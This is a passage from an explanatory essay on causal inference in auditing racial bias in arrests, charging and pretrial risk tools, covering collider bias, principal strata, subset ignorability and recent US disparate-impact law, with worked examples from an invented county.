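In this county every true effect has the same sign, partly because no officer arrests anyone for being white. Zhao and colleagues study police force after a stop, and show what can happen if some officers stop people for being white. They consider two component effects, the effect of minority race on the chance of a stop and its effect on the chance of force once a stop has happened. They assume that no hidden factor affects both the stop and the force. Even when both component effects are positive, which rules out a negative total effect, ATE_M=1 can be negative.

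In their first example both component effects are +1 percentage point, officers use force on 10% of the white civilians they stop, and only 1% of encounters involve a minority civilian. Out of 100,000 encounters, the police records would contain these stops:

| When officers make the stop | Recorded stops | Effect of minority race on the chance of force |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the person's race | 10,000 | +1 point |
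| Only if the person is in the minority | 60 | +11 points |
| Only if the person is white | 4,950 | −10 points |

The average over the 15,010 recorded stops is −2.6 points, while the total effect over all encounters is +0.26 points. (Zhao and colleagues print −0.0039 for the first figure because they don't divide by the share of encounters that end in a stop. The sign is the same.)

The reversal happens because the records contain very different fractions of the last two groups. In 6,000 of the 100,000 encounters, officers would stop a minority civilian but not a white one. The civilian is white in 5,940 of these, so there is no stop and no record. In another 5,000 encounters, officers would stop only a white civilian, and nearly all of these appear in the records. An average over recorded stops therefore includes most of the encounters in which being white led to a stop, but hardly any of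 those in which being in the minority would have.

ATT_M=1 can fail in the opposite direction. It can be +1.9 points even when both component effects are −1 point, meaning that officers treat minority civilians better on average at both steps. ATT_M=1 includes the minority civilians whom officers stopped because of their race, but leaves out the larger number whom officers left alone because of their race.

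These examples show that a reversal is possible, but the first one requires many stops that happen only because the civilian is white. Knox and colleagues assume there are no such stops, which is called mediator monotonicity. They accept that this isn't strictly true, since an officer might suspect a white person in a mostly black neighbourhood of being there to buy drugs, but they consider such stops rare. If they are right, ATE_M=1 can't be negative when both components are positive. Zhao and colleagues reply that anyone who makes this assumption has ruled out an average bias against white people in stops, and should tell readers so.

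The direct effect among stopped people doesn't have this problem in the first example. It is +1 point, the same as the component effect on force, because it doesn't take into account whether the stop would have happened.

### Where the process starts

In the invented county, the "total effect", despite its name, includes only what race does to a person from the moment an officer sees them. Gaebler and colleagues argue that this starting point is a choice, and that what counts as a total effect depends on it.

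In their example, police stop people and arrest some of them, and prosecutors charge some of those arrested. If the process begins with the arrest decision, the combined effect of race on arrest and charging is a total effect. But an analyst could begin earlier, with everyone the officers spotted, and treat the stop as the first decision. The same number, from the same comparison of the same people, is then a direct effect among those who were stopped.

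The choice of effect can change the result a lot if it also changes the population. Suppose the county's 1,000 black encounters came from 5,000 residents and its 1,000 white encounters from 10,000, only because commanders sent more patrols to black neighbourhoods. If the audit starts from the patrol decision, its population is all of these residents, and the tool flags 2% of the black residents and 0.6% of the white residents. The risk ratio is then 3.3 instead of 1.67, even though the officers and the tool are the same.

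An analyst could move the starting point back further, to where people live or which schools they attended. Gaebler and colleagues observe that even birth isn't a natural starting point, because the race of a child's parents had effects before the child was born. They think comparisons across generations may be essential for understanding systemic discrimination.

This is a good answer to the claim that the total effect measures all discrimination and the direct effect only part of it. Both effects leave out whatever came before their starting point. But renaming an estimand doesn't change the data needed to estimate it. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher who wants the combined effect on arrest and charging still can't restrict the data to arrested people, because arrest is one of the decisions under study.

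### The effect of introducing a tool

All of these estimands change a person's race and leave the tool in place. A county deciding whether to buy a tool has a different question, which is how the purchase would affect each racial group. Let J(1) be 1 if the judge would detain a person when the tool is available, and let J(0) be the same judge's decision without it. The comparison across groups is:

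E[J(1) − J(0) | D = b, M = 1] − E[J(1) − J(0) | D = w, M = 1]

Race only sorts people into groups here, so the formula avoids the whole debate about what it means to change it.

Suppose that without the tool, the judge detains 140 of the 200 arrested black people and 65 of the 100 arrested white people. With the tool, he detains exactly the people it flags, 100 black people and 60 white people. Detention falls from 70% to 50% for black people and from 65% to 60% for white people. The tool's effects are −20 and −5 points, a difference of −15 points, which favours black people.

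The same tool adds ten points to a person's chance of a flag when the file lists them as black, but it helps black defendants because it replaces a judge who was even harsher on them. A tool that ignores race can hurt black defendants if it replaces a judge who was lenient towards them. The Dane County result is likewise about the PSA's effect on judges, not whether race affects the score.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

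American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, and usually requires proof of intent. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that harms one group more than others without a good enough justification, whatever the motive.

Gaebler and colleagues say that the direct effect among the arrested corresponds closely to disparate treatment. In the invented county, it is the tool's response to the word "black" when everything else in the file is the same. The match is imperfect because software has no intentions, so a court would have to consider what the people who built or adopted the tool knew and meant to do.

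The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection is also mainly about intent. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*, trace this through Supreme Court decisions. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a disproportionate impact is relevant but doesn't make a law unconstitutional by itself. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), it required people alleging racially selective prosecution to show that prosecutors had spared similar people of another race. A similar claim about arrests in the invented county would depend on the 100 white people whom officers let go after minor offences, and the county's court has no file on any of them.

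Nguyen and colleagues connect disproportionate impact with what computer scientists call group fairness, meaning that some rate is equal across groups. If the rate is the share of arrested people who are flagged, testing for group fairness is the same as making the naive comparison. By that standard, the county's tool discriminates against white people.

None of the effects of race is an exact measure of disparate impact. The most developed rules on disparate impact are in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment. A worker must first show that a particular practice causes a racial disparity. The employer can answer that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. But the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that would reduce the disparity.

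The first step concerns the effect of a practice, so it is closer to the comparison with and without a tool than to any estimand that changes race. If courts applied the same rule to the county's tool, a total effect of +4 points wouldn't be enough, because it combines the effect of the tool with that of the arrests. The outcome might also depend on the population, because the tool flags a smaller share of black people than of white people among those arrested, but a larger share among those whom officers encountered.

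Disparate impact has lost most of its federal support since 2025. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers organisations that receive federal money, which can include police departments and courts. For decades, a Justice Department regulation barred them from using methods with discriminatory effects. The Department of Justice (2025) repealed the regulation on 10 December 2025, following an executive order that April, and now enforces Title VI only against intentional discrimination.

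The practical change may be modest. A 2001 Supreme Court decision had already stopped private plaintiffs from enforcing the regulation, and the department describes its enforcement since then as "minimal and sporadic". It counted just over 100 active Title VI investigations and reviews of all kinds for fiscal years 2020 to 2024.

The Education Department followed by dropping its version in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), and the health department has also issued a final rule (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). A court has also permanently barred the Environmental Protection Agency and the Justice Department from enforcing certain Title VI impact requirements against Louisiana entities (Dickerson, *La. federal judge vacates EPA disparate impact regulations*, 2026).

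Title VII hasn't changed, but the government now reads it more narrowly. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, limits liability to practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination and requires plaintiffs to show that the practice itself caused the disparity. The opinion doesn't end private lawsuits or claims under state law, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). State laws may also come under pressure because the 2025 executive order told the attorney general to determine whether federal law overrides them, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

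The Justice Department's Title VI rule still allows statistics on racial disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination, and recipients of federal funding should still have racial data available for the department. The choice of estimand matters a great deal for this use, because in the invented county the naive comparison would support the defence.

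## How comparing only arrested people biases an audit

In the invented county, the naive comparison makes a tool that penalises black people look ten points lenient towards them. Even if all 300 arrest files are accurate, the comparison is biased by which encounters led to an arrest. To trace that bias, we have to ask what each officer would have done with a civilian of the other race.

### Four kinds of encounter

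An officer either would or wouldn't arrest a black civilian in a given encounter, and either would or wouldn't arrest a white one. This gives four principal strata, with these numbers in the county:

| | Officer would arrest a white civilian | Officer wouldn't arrest a white civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Officer would arrest a black civilian | Arrested regardless of race: 200 | Arrested only if black: 200 |
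| Officer wouldn't arrest a black civilian | Arrested only if white: 0 | Never arrested: 1,600 |

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) reply to their critics in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, using assault and jaywalking as examples of different strata. Officers stop anyone they see committing assault, but they might stop a jaywalker only if that person belongs to a minority. Leavitt and colleagues point out that the same behaviour can also fall into different strata with different officers or in different places.

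Arrest records for either race can mix people who would have been arrested whatever their race with people arrested only because of their race. In the county, 100 black defendants would have been arrested whatever their race, and another 100 were arrested only because they are black. All 100 white defendants would have been arrested whatever their race.

A black defendant's file doesn't show which kind of arrest it was, and an auditor who knows only each defendant's race and whether the tool flagged them can't even tell whether race affected any arrests. The same totals could come from a county where officers ignore race but happen to meet twice as many black offenders, and where the tool really is lenient towards black people.

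### Why randomising race wouldn't help

Suppose a researcher could assign the civilian's race in each encounter by flipping a coin. On average, each race would then have 100 encounters with a serious offence, 100 with a minor offence and 800 with none. These are the numbers the county already has, so the naive comparison would give −10 points even though race was randomized.

Knox and colleagues explain that randomisation makes groups alike when race is assigned, but a comparison of arrested people needs the groups to still be alike after officers have responded to race. For an audit of the tool, randomising race again after the arrest would solve the problem, as would scoring each file under both races.

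### Splitting the ten-point gap

Take the 200 files on black defendants and change "black" to "white" in all of them. The tool would flag 60 of the 100 serious cases and 20 of the 100 minor ones, or 40% overall. This figure splits the naive comparison into two parts:

50% − 60% = (50% − 40%) + (40% − 60%) = +10 points − 20 points

The +10 compares the same files under two races, so it is the direct effect. The −20 compares black defendants' files with white defendants' files when race is listed as "white" on all of them, so the tool's response to race can't explain it. That difference comes from the 100 minor cases that officers added to the black group and not to the white group, and it is large enough to reverse the sign of the result.

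The error is larger for estimands that count the arrest as part of the harm. ATT_M=1, the total effect for arrested black people, is +20 points, so the naive comparison is 30 points too low. It uses the 60% flag rate of arrested white people to represent what would have happened to arrested black people if they had been white. Half of those black people wouldn't have been arrested at all, so the correct figure is 30%. Knox and colleagues derive the general formula, which in the county's terms is:

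naive comparison − ATT_M=1 = −(flag rate for white people arrested regardless of race) × (share of black arrests that depend on race) = −60 × 0.5 = −30 points

More control variables don't remove this error if some arrests still depend on race among people with the same recorded details.

### Suspicion as a hidden cause

A causal diagram shows the same problem without sorting encounters into strata:

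race → arrest ← suspicion → later decision

Race may also affect the later decision directly, and this is the effect an audit is meant to measure. "Suspicion" represents anything missing from the records that makes an officer more ready to act. Among all encounters, the path through suspicion creates no link between race and the later decision. But arrest is a collider on that path, so looking only at arrested people creates a link.

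An auditor would like to control for the officer's suspicion, but it is hard to record. Knox and colleagues note that even detailed police narratives are a poor substitute because officers have legal incentives to distort them. An officer who needs to justify an arrest has a reason to describe his suspicion as strong.

Whether selection on arrest leaves black defendants with weaker cases against them than white defendants depends on how race and evidence combine in the decision to arrest. In the example below, a tool ignores race and flags 60% of defendants with strong evidence against them and 20% of those with weak evidence. Each racial group has 100 encounters with strong evidence and 100 with weak evidence. Officers arrest 80 of the black civilians with strong evidence against them and 40 of those with weak evidence. The table varies how many white civilians they arrest.

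| Where race multiplies arrests more | White arrests, strong evidence | White arrests, weak evidence | Black-to-white ratio, strong | Black-to-white ratio, weak | Naive gap in flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence | 50 | 10 | 1.6 | 4 | −6.7 points |
| Neither | 40 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Strong evidence | 20 | 30 | 4 | 1.3 | +10.7 points |

The tool doesn't use race, so race has no direct effect on the score and the whole gap is selection bias. In all three versions, officers arrest black people more readily at both levels of evidence, yet the tool can look biased against white people, neutral, or biased against black people.

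The direction of the bias depends on the proportional increase in arrests, not the number added. When race matters more for weak evidence, being black adds 30 arrests at each level of evidence, but this is a much larger proportional increase where officers would otherwise make only 10. Black defendants therefore have weaker cases on average. *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2016) proves more generally that two unrelated causes of selection become positively related among the selected cases if together they multiply the chance of selection by more than the product of their separate effects, and negatively related if they multiply it by less.

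If race and evidence were already related before any arrests, selection multiplies their existing odds ratio by a factor that depends only on this interaction, as *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale* (Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues, 2023) shows. In the table, the factor is the ratio for strong evidence divided by the ratio for weak evidence, so it is 0.4, 1 or 3. The rule is exact for odds ratios, but a ratio of probabilities can shift even without an interaction if race and evidence were already related.

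Their simulations also imply that an analyst could find no interaction in a logistic model of arrest and still have collider bias. In logistic regression, which analysts often use, "no interaction" means that race multiplies the odds of arrest equally at every level of suspicion, which isn't the same as multiplying the probability equally. When selection in the simulations followed a logistic model, the bias was not proportional to the interaction in that model, but it was still proportional to the interaction on the probability scale.

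### The assumptions behind underestimation

Knox and colleagues prove that, under four assumptions, the naive comparison understates discrimination against minorities or at best estimates it correctly. Their paper is about police use of force after a stop, but the assumptions carry over to a risk score's flag after an arrest.

| Assumption | What it says | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Y(b, 0) = Y(w, 0) = 0: without a recorded arrest, the later outcome can't happen | Force or flags that never enter the records |
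| Mediator monotonicity | M(b) ≥ M(w) in every encounter | People arrested only because they are white |
| Relative nonseverity of racial stops | With the person's race held fixed, the later outcome is at least as common among people arrested regardless of race as among people arrested only if black | Race-dependent arrests that carry a higher risk than the rest |
| Treatment ignorability | Among encounters with the same recorded details, race is as good as random | Unrecorded differences between the situations in which police meet black and white civilians |

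The assumption of mandatory reporting holds almost automatically for a tool that scores only people booked into jail. It is less secure for police use of force, where officers may leave minor incidents unreported, as Knox and colleagues accept. They also accept that monotonicity is at best approximately true.

Treatment ignorability is a strong assumption, and Knox and colleagues don't claim that it holds. They argue that selection would remain a problem even if it did. The assumption fails, for example, if police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily and the analyst doesn't adjust for neighbourhood. Leavitt and colleagues describe a subtler failure within a single patrol area. An officer who associates minorities with crime may spend more time around buildings where they live. If that officer is also quicker than other officers to use force on people of any race, minority civilians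 will experience more force even if no officer treats two people differently because of race.

Relative nonseverity determines the sign of the bias in the direct effect. Rearranging the appendix's formula gives:

naive comparison − direct effect = −r × (s_b × G_w + s_w × G_b)

Here r is the share of black arrests that depend on race, and s_b and s_w are the black and white shares of all arrests. The severity gaps, G_w and G_b, are each the flag rate for people arrested regardless of race minus the flag rate for people arrested only if black. G_w is calculated with every file marked "white" and G_b with every file marked "black". In the county, both gaps are 40 points, so the bias is −0.5 × (⅔ × 40 + ⅓ × 40) = −20 points, as before.

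Under the assumption, neither gap is negative, so the bias can't be positive. The bias disappears if race affects no arrests or if race-dependent arrests carry the same risk as the others. The naive comparison also can't exceed ATE_M=1, the average total effect among the arrested. Under monotonicity, that effect is at least as large as the direct effect, because people arrested only if black would have had no flag if white.

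Zhao and colleagues show that an analyst can avoid two of these assumptions, monotonicity and relative nonseverity, by estimating the causal risk ratio instead.

### When the bias goes the other way

The political scientist Macartan Humphreys accepts Knox and colleagues' proof but questions how much their result depends on relative nonseverity. He assumes monotonicity and a hidden factor, such as suspicion, that makes the later outcome more likely. Under these conditions, he shows, relative nonseverity means that race multiplies the chance of a stop by no more in high-suspicion cases than in low-suspicion ones. The assumption therefore excludes the cases in which the naive comparison would overstate the direct effect.

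The table of strong and weak evidence shows why. When race affects arrest more in cases with strong evidence, 20 of the 50 people in each group who are arrested regardless of race have strong evidence against them, or 40%. Among people arrested only if black, 60 of 70 do, or 86%. So the arrests that depend on race are the more severe ones, contrary to the assumption.

Humphreys describes the case of no bias as the border between underestimation and overestimation. According to him, the condition that Gaebler and colleagues use to defend comparisons among arrested people lies on this border.

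His main example has two kinds of police officer. Diligent officers make many stops but rarely use force. Lazy officers make few stops but are very violent towards the minority civilians they stop. Suppose each kind of officer has 1,000 encounters with minority civilians and 1,000 with white civilians.

| | Diligent officers | Lazy officers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops of minority civilians | 600 | 200 | 800 |
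| Stops of white civilians | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| Force against minority civilians | 120 (20%) | 180 (90%) | 300 |
| Force against white civilians | 50 (10%) | 10 (10%) | 60 |

An analyst who doesn't know which officers are lazy would calculate these effects:

- The naive comparison is 300/800 − 60/600 = 0.275, which Humphreys rounds to 0.28.
- The direct effect is 0.10 in the diligent officers' 1,100 stops and 0.80 in the lazy officers' 300 stops, for an average of 0.25.
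- ATE_M=1 is 0.26. It is slightly higher because officers wouldn't have stopped 200 of the minority civilians if they had been white, so those civilians would have had no risk of force.
- The total effect over all encounters is 300/2,000 − 60/2,000 = 0.12.

The naive comparison overestimates all three effects. Being in the minority multiplies the chance of a stop by 1.2 with a diligent officer and by 2 with a lazy one. Lazy officers therefore make half of the 200 race-dependent stops but only a sixth of the stops that would have happened anyway. Officers use force against minority civilians in 55% of the race-dependent stops and 32% of the others. With these figures, the bias formula gives +0.025, the difference between 0.275 and 0.25.

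Humphreys stresses that small changes to the numbers in the example leave its conclusion intact. That is enough to show that underestimation isn't guaranteed. But the comparison with the total effect is weaker evidence than it looks. The total effect averages over thousands of encounters with no stop, so a naive comparison could easily exceed it even if officers ignored race when deciding whom to stop.

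The naive comparison still underestimates ATT_M=1, which is 0.30 in this example. The formula for that bias needs only the other three assumptions, not relative nonseverity, because some stopped minority civilians would have avoided both the stop and the force if they had been white. A researcher counting this way how many minority civilians suffered force because of their race would still get too low a number.

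The naive comparison can overestimate the direct effect while underestimating ATE_M=1. In another of Humphreys's set-ups, officers stop white civilians in 5% of low-suspicion encounters and 10% of high-suspicion ones. Suppose the figures for minority civilians are 15% and 50%. Officers use force in 10% of low-suspicion and 20% of high-suspicion stops of white civilians, and in 30% and 40% of the corresponding minority stops. The direct effect is 20 points and ATE_M=1 is 31 points, but the naive comparison gives 21. An analyst who relied on it would estimate the effect on officers' behaviour after a stop almost correctly but miss about a third of the combined effect among the people stopped.

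### Which direction is likely for a risk score?

For police use of force, relative nonseverity seems a reasonable starting point. Officers usually have more discretion over minor offences, and high arrest rates for serious ones limit how much being black can raise the chance of arrest. If officers arrest 80% of the white people they see committing a serious offence, being black can multiply that chance by at most 1.25, compared with up to 20 for a minor offence for which they arrest 5% of white people.

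A similar argument applies to bail, because judges respond to the seriousness of the charge and the strength of the evidence. If race affects arrests most in minor or weak cases, a naive comparison of black and white defendants will tend to understate any extra harshness toward black defendants. Humphreys's example of lazy officers is a reason for caution here too, because a few officers with unusual habits could account for many of the race-dependent arrests.

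The PSA's score for the risk of a new arrest depends on age and past record, not on the current charge, so "severity" here refers to the score rather than the seriousness of the charge. Relative nonseverity would mean that people arrested only because they are black have scores no higher, on average, than people who would have been arrested whatever their race.

Discrimination in arrests could shift the black group's scores in either direction. An officer might arrest a black man with no record for something trivial, which would add low scores to the black group. Or an officer might check the names of two men, find that both have a pending charge, and arrest only the black one. Arrests like that would add high scores to the black group, and the naive comparison would then exaggerate any penalty the score imposed on black people.

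Evidence that arrests are biased doesn't establish the direction of collider bias. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) finds that the bias in its COMPAS data is similar in size to the bias other researchers have measured in arrests. It treats this as a strong indication, though not proof, that biased arrests are the cause. It also cites an estimate of a sevenfold racial difference in the likelihood of arrest, but the same overall ratio can occur with different collider biases. In the table of strong and weak evidence, officers arrest twice as many black people as white people both when race matters more for weak evidence and when it matters equally, yet the naive gap is −6.7 points in the first case and zero in the second.

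An auditor needs two separate ratios, one among people who would score high and one among people who would score low. The effect of race probably isn't constant across situations. Huang and colleagues found that New York police treat black people differently in mostly white neighbourhoods, and the finding holds even under large violations of the study's assumptions. The two ratios are therefore unlikely to be exactly equal, but the finding doesn't show which is larger.

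The uncertainty matters less for the PSA, because its public scoring table gives no points for race. It matters more for a score like COMPAS when the auditor lacks some of the inputs. A hidden input such as age at first arrest could then affect both the score and an officer's decision to make an arrest. The auditor can't safely assume either underestimation or overestimation, and should work out how the result would change under each.

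## When data on arrested people are enough: the dispute over subset ignorability

Knox and colleagues warned in their original article that comparing black and white defendants whose files are alike often isn't enough to correct the naive comparison, which can be wrong in either direction. If police discriminate in choosing whom to investigate, many effects of race can't be worked out from police records without strong, untestable assumptions, even for the people they investigated. Gaebler and colleagues argue that the direct effect among the arrested can be an exception. An auditor may be able to estimate it without knowing why officers arrested anyone.

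Because a prosecutor perceives a defendant's race only after the arrest, that perception can't have influenced who is in the data. Black and white defendants may still differ in ways that matter to the prosecutor but that the auditor can't see. Gaebler and colleagues regard this as omitted-variable bias, the same problem that affects any study without random assignment.

### Two conditions and a theorem

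The first condition is subset ignorability:

Y(z, 1) ⊥ Z | X, M = 1, for z = b and z = w

Here Z is race as the prosecutor perceives it, X is everything the auditor has on record about the case except race, M = 1 means that there was an arrest, and ⊥ means "is independent of". Suppose all arrested people with the same recorded details were listed as white in their files. The condition requires that the prosecutor would then charge the same share of those actually listed as black as of those actually listed as white. The same must be true if they were all listed as black.

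Suppose prosecutors' decisions depend partly on witness statements that the auditor doesn't have, and white defendants' files contain such statements more often. Subset ignorability then fails. Missing information causes this failure only if it affects the decision and its distribution differs by race among arrested people with the same recorded details.

The second condition is overlap:

Pr(Z = z | X = x, M = 1) > 0, for both races and every x in the data

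Overlap means that every kind of case includes both black and white defendants. An auditor can check this by counting files. Counting can't test subset ignorability, because that assumption concerns the decisions that would have been made if defendants had been of a different race.

Under these two conditions, Gaebler and colleagues prove that:

direct effect = Σₓ E[Y | Z = b, X = x, M = 1] · Pr(X = x | M = 1) − Σₓ E[Y | Z = w, X = x, M = 1] · Pr(X = x | M = 1)

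The proof uses the fact that the direct effect is a weighted average of the effects in each kind of case. Within one kind of case, subset ignorability lets the black defendants represent how the prosecutor would treat everyone if all the files said "black", and the white defendants do the same for "white". Overlap guarantees that each kind of case includes defendants of both races. The prosecutor's actual decisions can then replace the hypothetical ones, so the direct effect can be calculated from court files.

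To use the formula, an auditor sorts the files into groups with the same recorded details, finds the difference between black and white rates in each group, and averages the differences, weighting each by the group's share of all arrests. This is called the stratified estimator. When there are many details and few files, the groups become tiny, so most researchers use a regression instead. The regression relies on the same two conditions and adds assumptions about how the details combine.

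### Overlap in the invented county

In the invented county, officers arrested 100 black people and no white people for minor offences. The formula uses the flag rate of white people arrested for minor offences, which can't be calculated because there were no such arrests. Gaebler and colleagues accept that their estimator can fail when discrimination in arrests is this extreme.

The auditor could drop the 100 minor cases and report only the +10 points for the 200 serious ones. This is honest, but it leaves out the cases in which officers discriminated, and the tool might be harsher in those cases too.

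A regression wouldn't reveal the gap. A model fitted to the 300 files with one term for race and one for seriousness gives +10 points because it assumes that the racial difference is the same in minor and serious cases. That happens to be true in this county. If the tool would have flagged only 5% of minor cases marked "white" instead of 20%, the real average effect would be +15 points, but the regression would still give +10.

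Suppose instead that officers had also arrested 20 of the 100 white people they saw committing minor offences.

| | Black arrests | White arrests | Black flag rate | White flag rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious offences | 100 | 100 | 70% | 60% | +10 points |
| Minor offences | 100 | 20 | 30% | 20% | +10 points |
| All arrests | 200 | 120 | 50% | 53.3% | −3.3 points |

Officers are still five times as likely to arrest a black person as a white person for a minor offence, and the naive comparison still has the wrong sign. But both groups now contain both races, and the stratified estimator gives the correct answer, +10 points.

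It isn't a precise answer. Gaebler and colleagues give a formula for the standard error:

SE = √ Σₓ (nₓ / n)² · [c_bx(1 − c_bx) / n_bx + c_wx(1 − c_wx) / n_wx]

Here n is the number of files, nₓ is the number in group x, and c_bx and c_wx are the black and white flag rates in that group, based on n_bx and n_wx files. For the table, the standard error is 5.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +21 points. Much of the uncertainty comes from having only 20 white files in the minor group. An audit that meets the overlap condition can still produce an estimate too imprecise to be informative.

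### A simulated prosecutor

Gaebler and colleagues test the theorem on simulated drug arrests. Officers see 30% of white people and 20% of black people dealing, and they are more likely to arrest dealers and more likely to arrest black people. Their reports are sometimes false, and they falsely accuse black people of dealing more often than white people. The prosecutor decides whether to charge using only the report, the person's earlier drug convictions and their race. The simulation raises a black person's chance of arrest by between 20 and 40 percentage points, and their chance of being charged by an amount in the same range.

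The simulation covers 25 combinations of the two penalties, with 10,000 data sets for each. An analyst who has the reports recovers the true effect on charging every time, apart from random error, and 94% to 96% of the 95% confidence intervals contain it. An analyst who has only race and earlier convictions underestimates the effect in all 25 combinations, and 1% to 30% of the intervals contain the true effect.

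The analyst underestimates the effect because the black people arrested are less likely to have been dealing. With the smallest arrest penalty, the simulation's settings imply that a third of them had been dealing, compared with 63% of the white people arrested. The reports partly reflect this difference, so the prosecutor sees milder reports on black defendants. The milder reports lower black defendants' charge rate, which hides some of the unequal treatment from an analyst who doesn't have the reports. The error is modest because a report of dealing adds only 20 percentage points to the chance of a charge. If the true effect were 20 points, the analyst would find about 18. In samples of 100,000 people, that error is still large enough for most confidence intervals to miss the true effect.

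The analyst in this simulation needs to know what the prosecutor read, not what the officer saw. Even the false reports don't distort the estimate, because the prosecutor relied on them too, though they would matter a great deal in a study of the officer.

### Felony charges in a real county

Gaebler and colleagues then apply the method to felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. Their analysis of race uses 25,918 arrests, 14,686 of black people and 11,232 of non-Hispanic white people, although they mention about 20,000 in the paper's introduction. The county apparently recorded Hispanic people as white, so the researchers inferred who was Hispanic from surnames. A separate analysis of gender uses 34,871 arrests.

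Prosecutors charged 51% of the black arrestees and 50% of the white ones. The files include criminal history, the alleged offences, the time and place, and whether there was a weapon, an elderly victim, gang involvement or body-camera footage. After regression adjustment for these factors, the estimated direct effect of being black is −0.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.8 to +0.2). For being male, it is +2.5 points (+1.4 to +3.7).

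To check overlap, the researchers estimated each person's probability of being black given the rest of the file. Few of these probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so they kept all the cases. But overlap is very thin for some offences. The kidnapping cases involve twelve black people and one white person, so the regression has to rely on data from other offences.

Subset ignorability is harder to defend. The regression predicts charges well. Given a charged case and an uncharged one, it ranks the charged case higher 86% of the time. But the data lack some information that prosecutors use, such as forensic evidence, and Gaebler and colleagues say the condition probably doesn't hold exactly.

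They therefore use Cinelli and Hazlett's 2020 method to ask how strong a missing factor would have to be to change the result. The answer depends on how much of the remaining variation in charging and in race the factor explains. For comparison, the researchers remove known factors from the regression and measure how much each one explained. A missing factor as strong as criminal history or the presence of a weapon couldn't reverse the sign of either estimate, but one as strong as the alleged offences or the district could reverse the sign for race. In the most extreme case, where the missing factor is as strong as everything on file except the offences, the effect of race could be more than 13 points.

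For race, the size matters more than the sign, because the interval already includes zero. The extreme case would require a single missing factor to matter as much as nearly everything in the file. Gaebler and colleagues conclude that race has a limited effect on charging in this county. That seems reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about what prosecutors knew that isn't in the data.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. The two experiments described earlier, one that hid race from prosecutors and one that varied it in hypothetical cases, found little or no racial bias in charging. Neither experiment relies on subset ignorability, because the researchers controlled what prosecutors read. But Rehavi and Starr, who followed nearly 40,000 people through the federal system, found that prosecutors' use of charges with mandatory minimum sentences was a main cause of the gap between the sentences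 of black and white defendants.

### The knife-edge objection

Knox and colleagues replied in August 2020 to an early draft of the paper, and revised their reply that September. Their central argument uses the principal strata from the last section. Let r_b be the share of black arrests that happen only because the person is black, and r_w the share of white arrests that happen only because the person is white. Let A be the rate of the later outcome for people whom officers would arrest whatever their race, B the rate for those arrested only if black, and W the rate for those arrested only if white. If race is as good as random at the start of the encounter, subset ignorability holds only when:

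r_b × (A − B) = r_w × (A − W)

The equation must hold when all the rates assume that people are black, and again when they all assume that people are white.

One of their examples shows how precise the balance has to be. Two thirds of minority stops and one third of white stops depend on race. If everyone belonged to a minority, officers would use force in 100% of the stops that would happen regardless of race, 75% of the stops that happen only to minorities, and 50% of the stops that happen only to white people. Both sides of the equation then equal 16.7 points. If the 75% were 70%, the left side would be 20 points and subset ignorability would fail.

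If officers never stop people for being white, the right side of the equation is zero, so the equation holds only if race affects no stops or A equals B. For A to equal B, officers would have to be as violent towards a jaywalker as towards someone committing assault. In the invented county, before any adjustment for seriousness, half of black arrests depend on race and A exceeds B by 40 points. The two sides therefore differ by 20 points, which is the selection bias calculated earlier.

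Knox and colleagues prove that if black and white encounters also differed from the start in ways that nobody recorded, subset ignorability fails unless the omitted-variable bias exactly cancels the selection bias. They call this a knife-edge condition, because if the rates were drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of exact cancellation would be zero. They borrow Judea Pearl's comparison to someone who sees a picture of a chair and suggests that it may show two chairs, one exactly hiding the other.

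Gaebler and colleagues agree that randomising race at the encounter isn't enough. In an appendix to the published paper, they imagine officers who arrest every black person and half of white people, and a prosecutor who charges everyone in the data. The officers would have let a third of the arrested people go if they were white. Nobody can observe whether the prosecutor would have charged these people in that case, so the data fit both a direct effect of zero and one of 33 percentage points.

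They disagree about why A and B might be equal. In the version of the county with 20 arrests of white people for minor offences, 80 of the 100 arrests of black people for minor offences depend on race and 20 don't. The tool can't distinguish the two groups because all 100 files are marked "minor". If the files recorded everyone's race as white, it would flag 20% of each group. So A equals B among the minor cases. This equality follows from adjusting for seriousness, which removes the only route by which an officer's reasons could affect the tool.

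In their revised reply, Knox and colleagues recognise this possibility and list situations in which subset ignorability holds automatically: either race doesn't affect who is stopped, or no unrecorded factor affects both the stop and the later decision. They find this implausible for police violence, but add that such reasoning may be useful in other settings. The simulated prosecutor is one of those settings when the analyst has the reports. Without them, the behaviour that the officer saw is an unrecorded factor affecting both the arrest and the charge, so the objection applies in full.

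The zero probability is also less damaging than it sounds, because an audit needs the bias only to be small, not exactly zero. If no arrests happen only to white people and half of black arrests depend on race, a 40-point gap between A and B produces a 20-point error, while a 2-point gap produces a 1-point error. Knox and colleagues plot how quickly the error grows away from perfect balance, but in their scenarios the rates of force differ widely between strata. Detailed files can shrink those differences, but how much depends on the files and can't be derived from the theorem.

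### One decider or two

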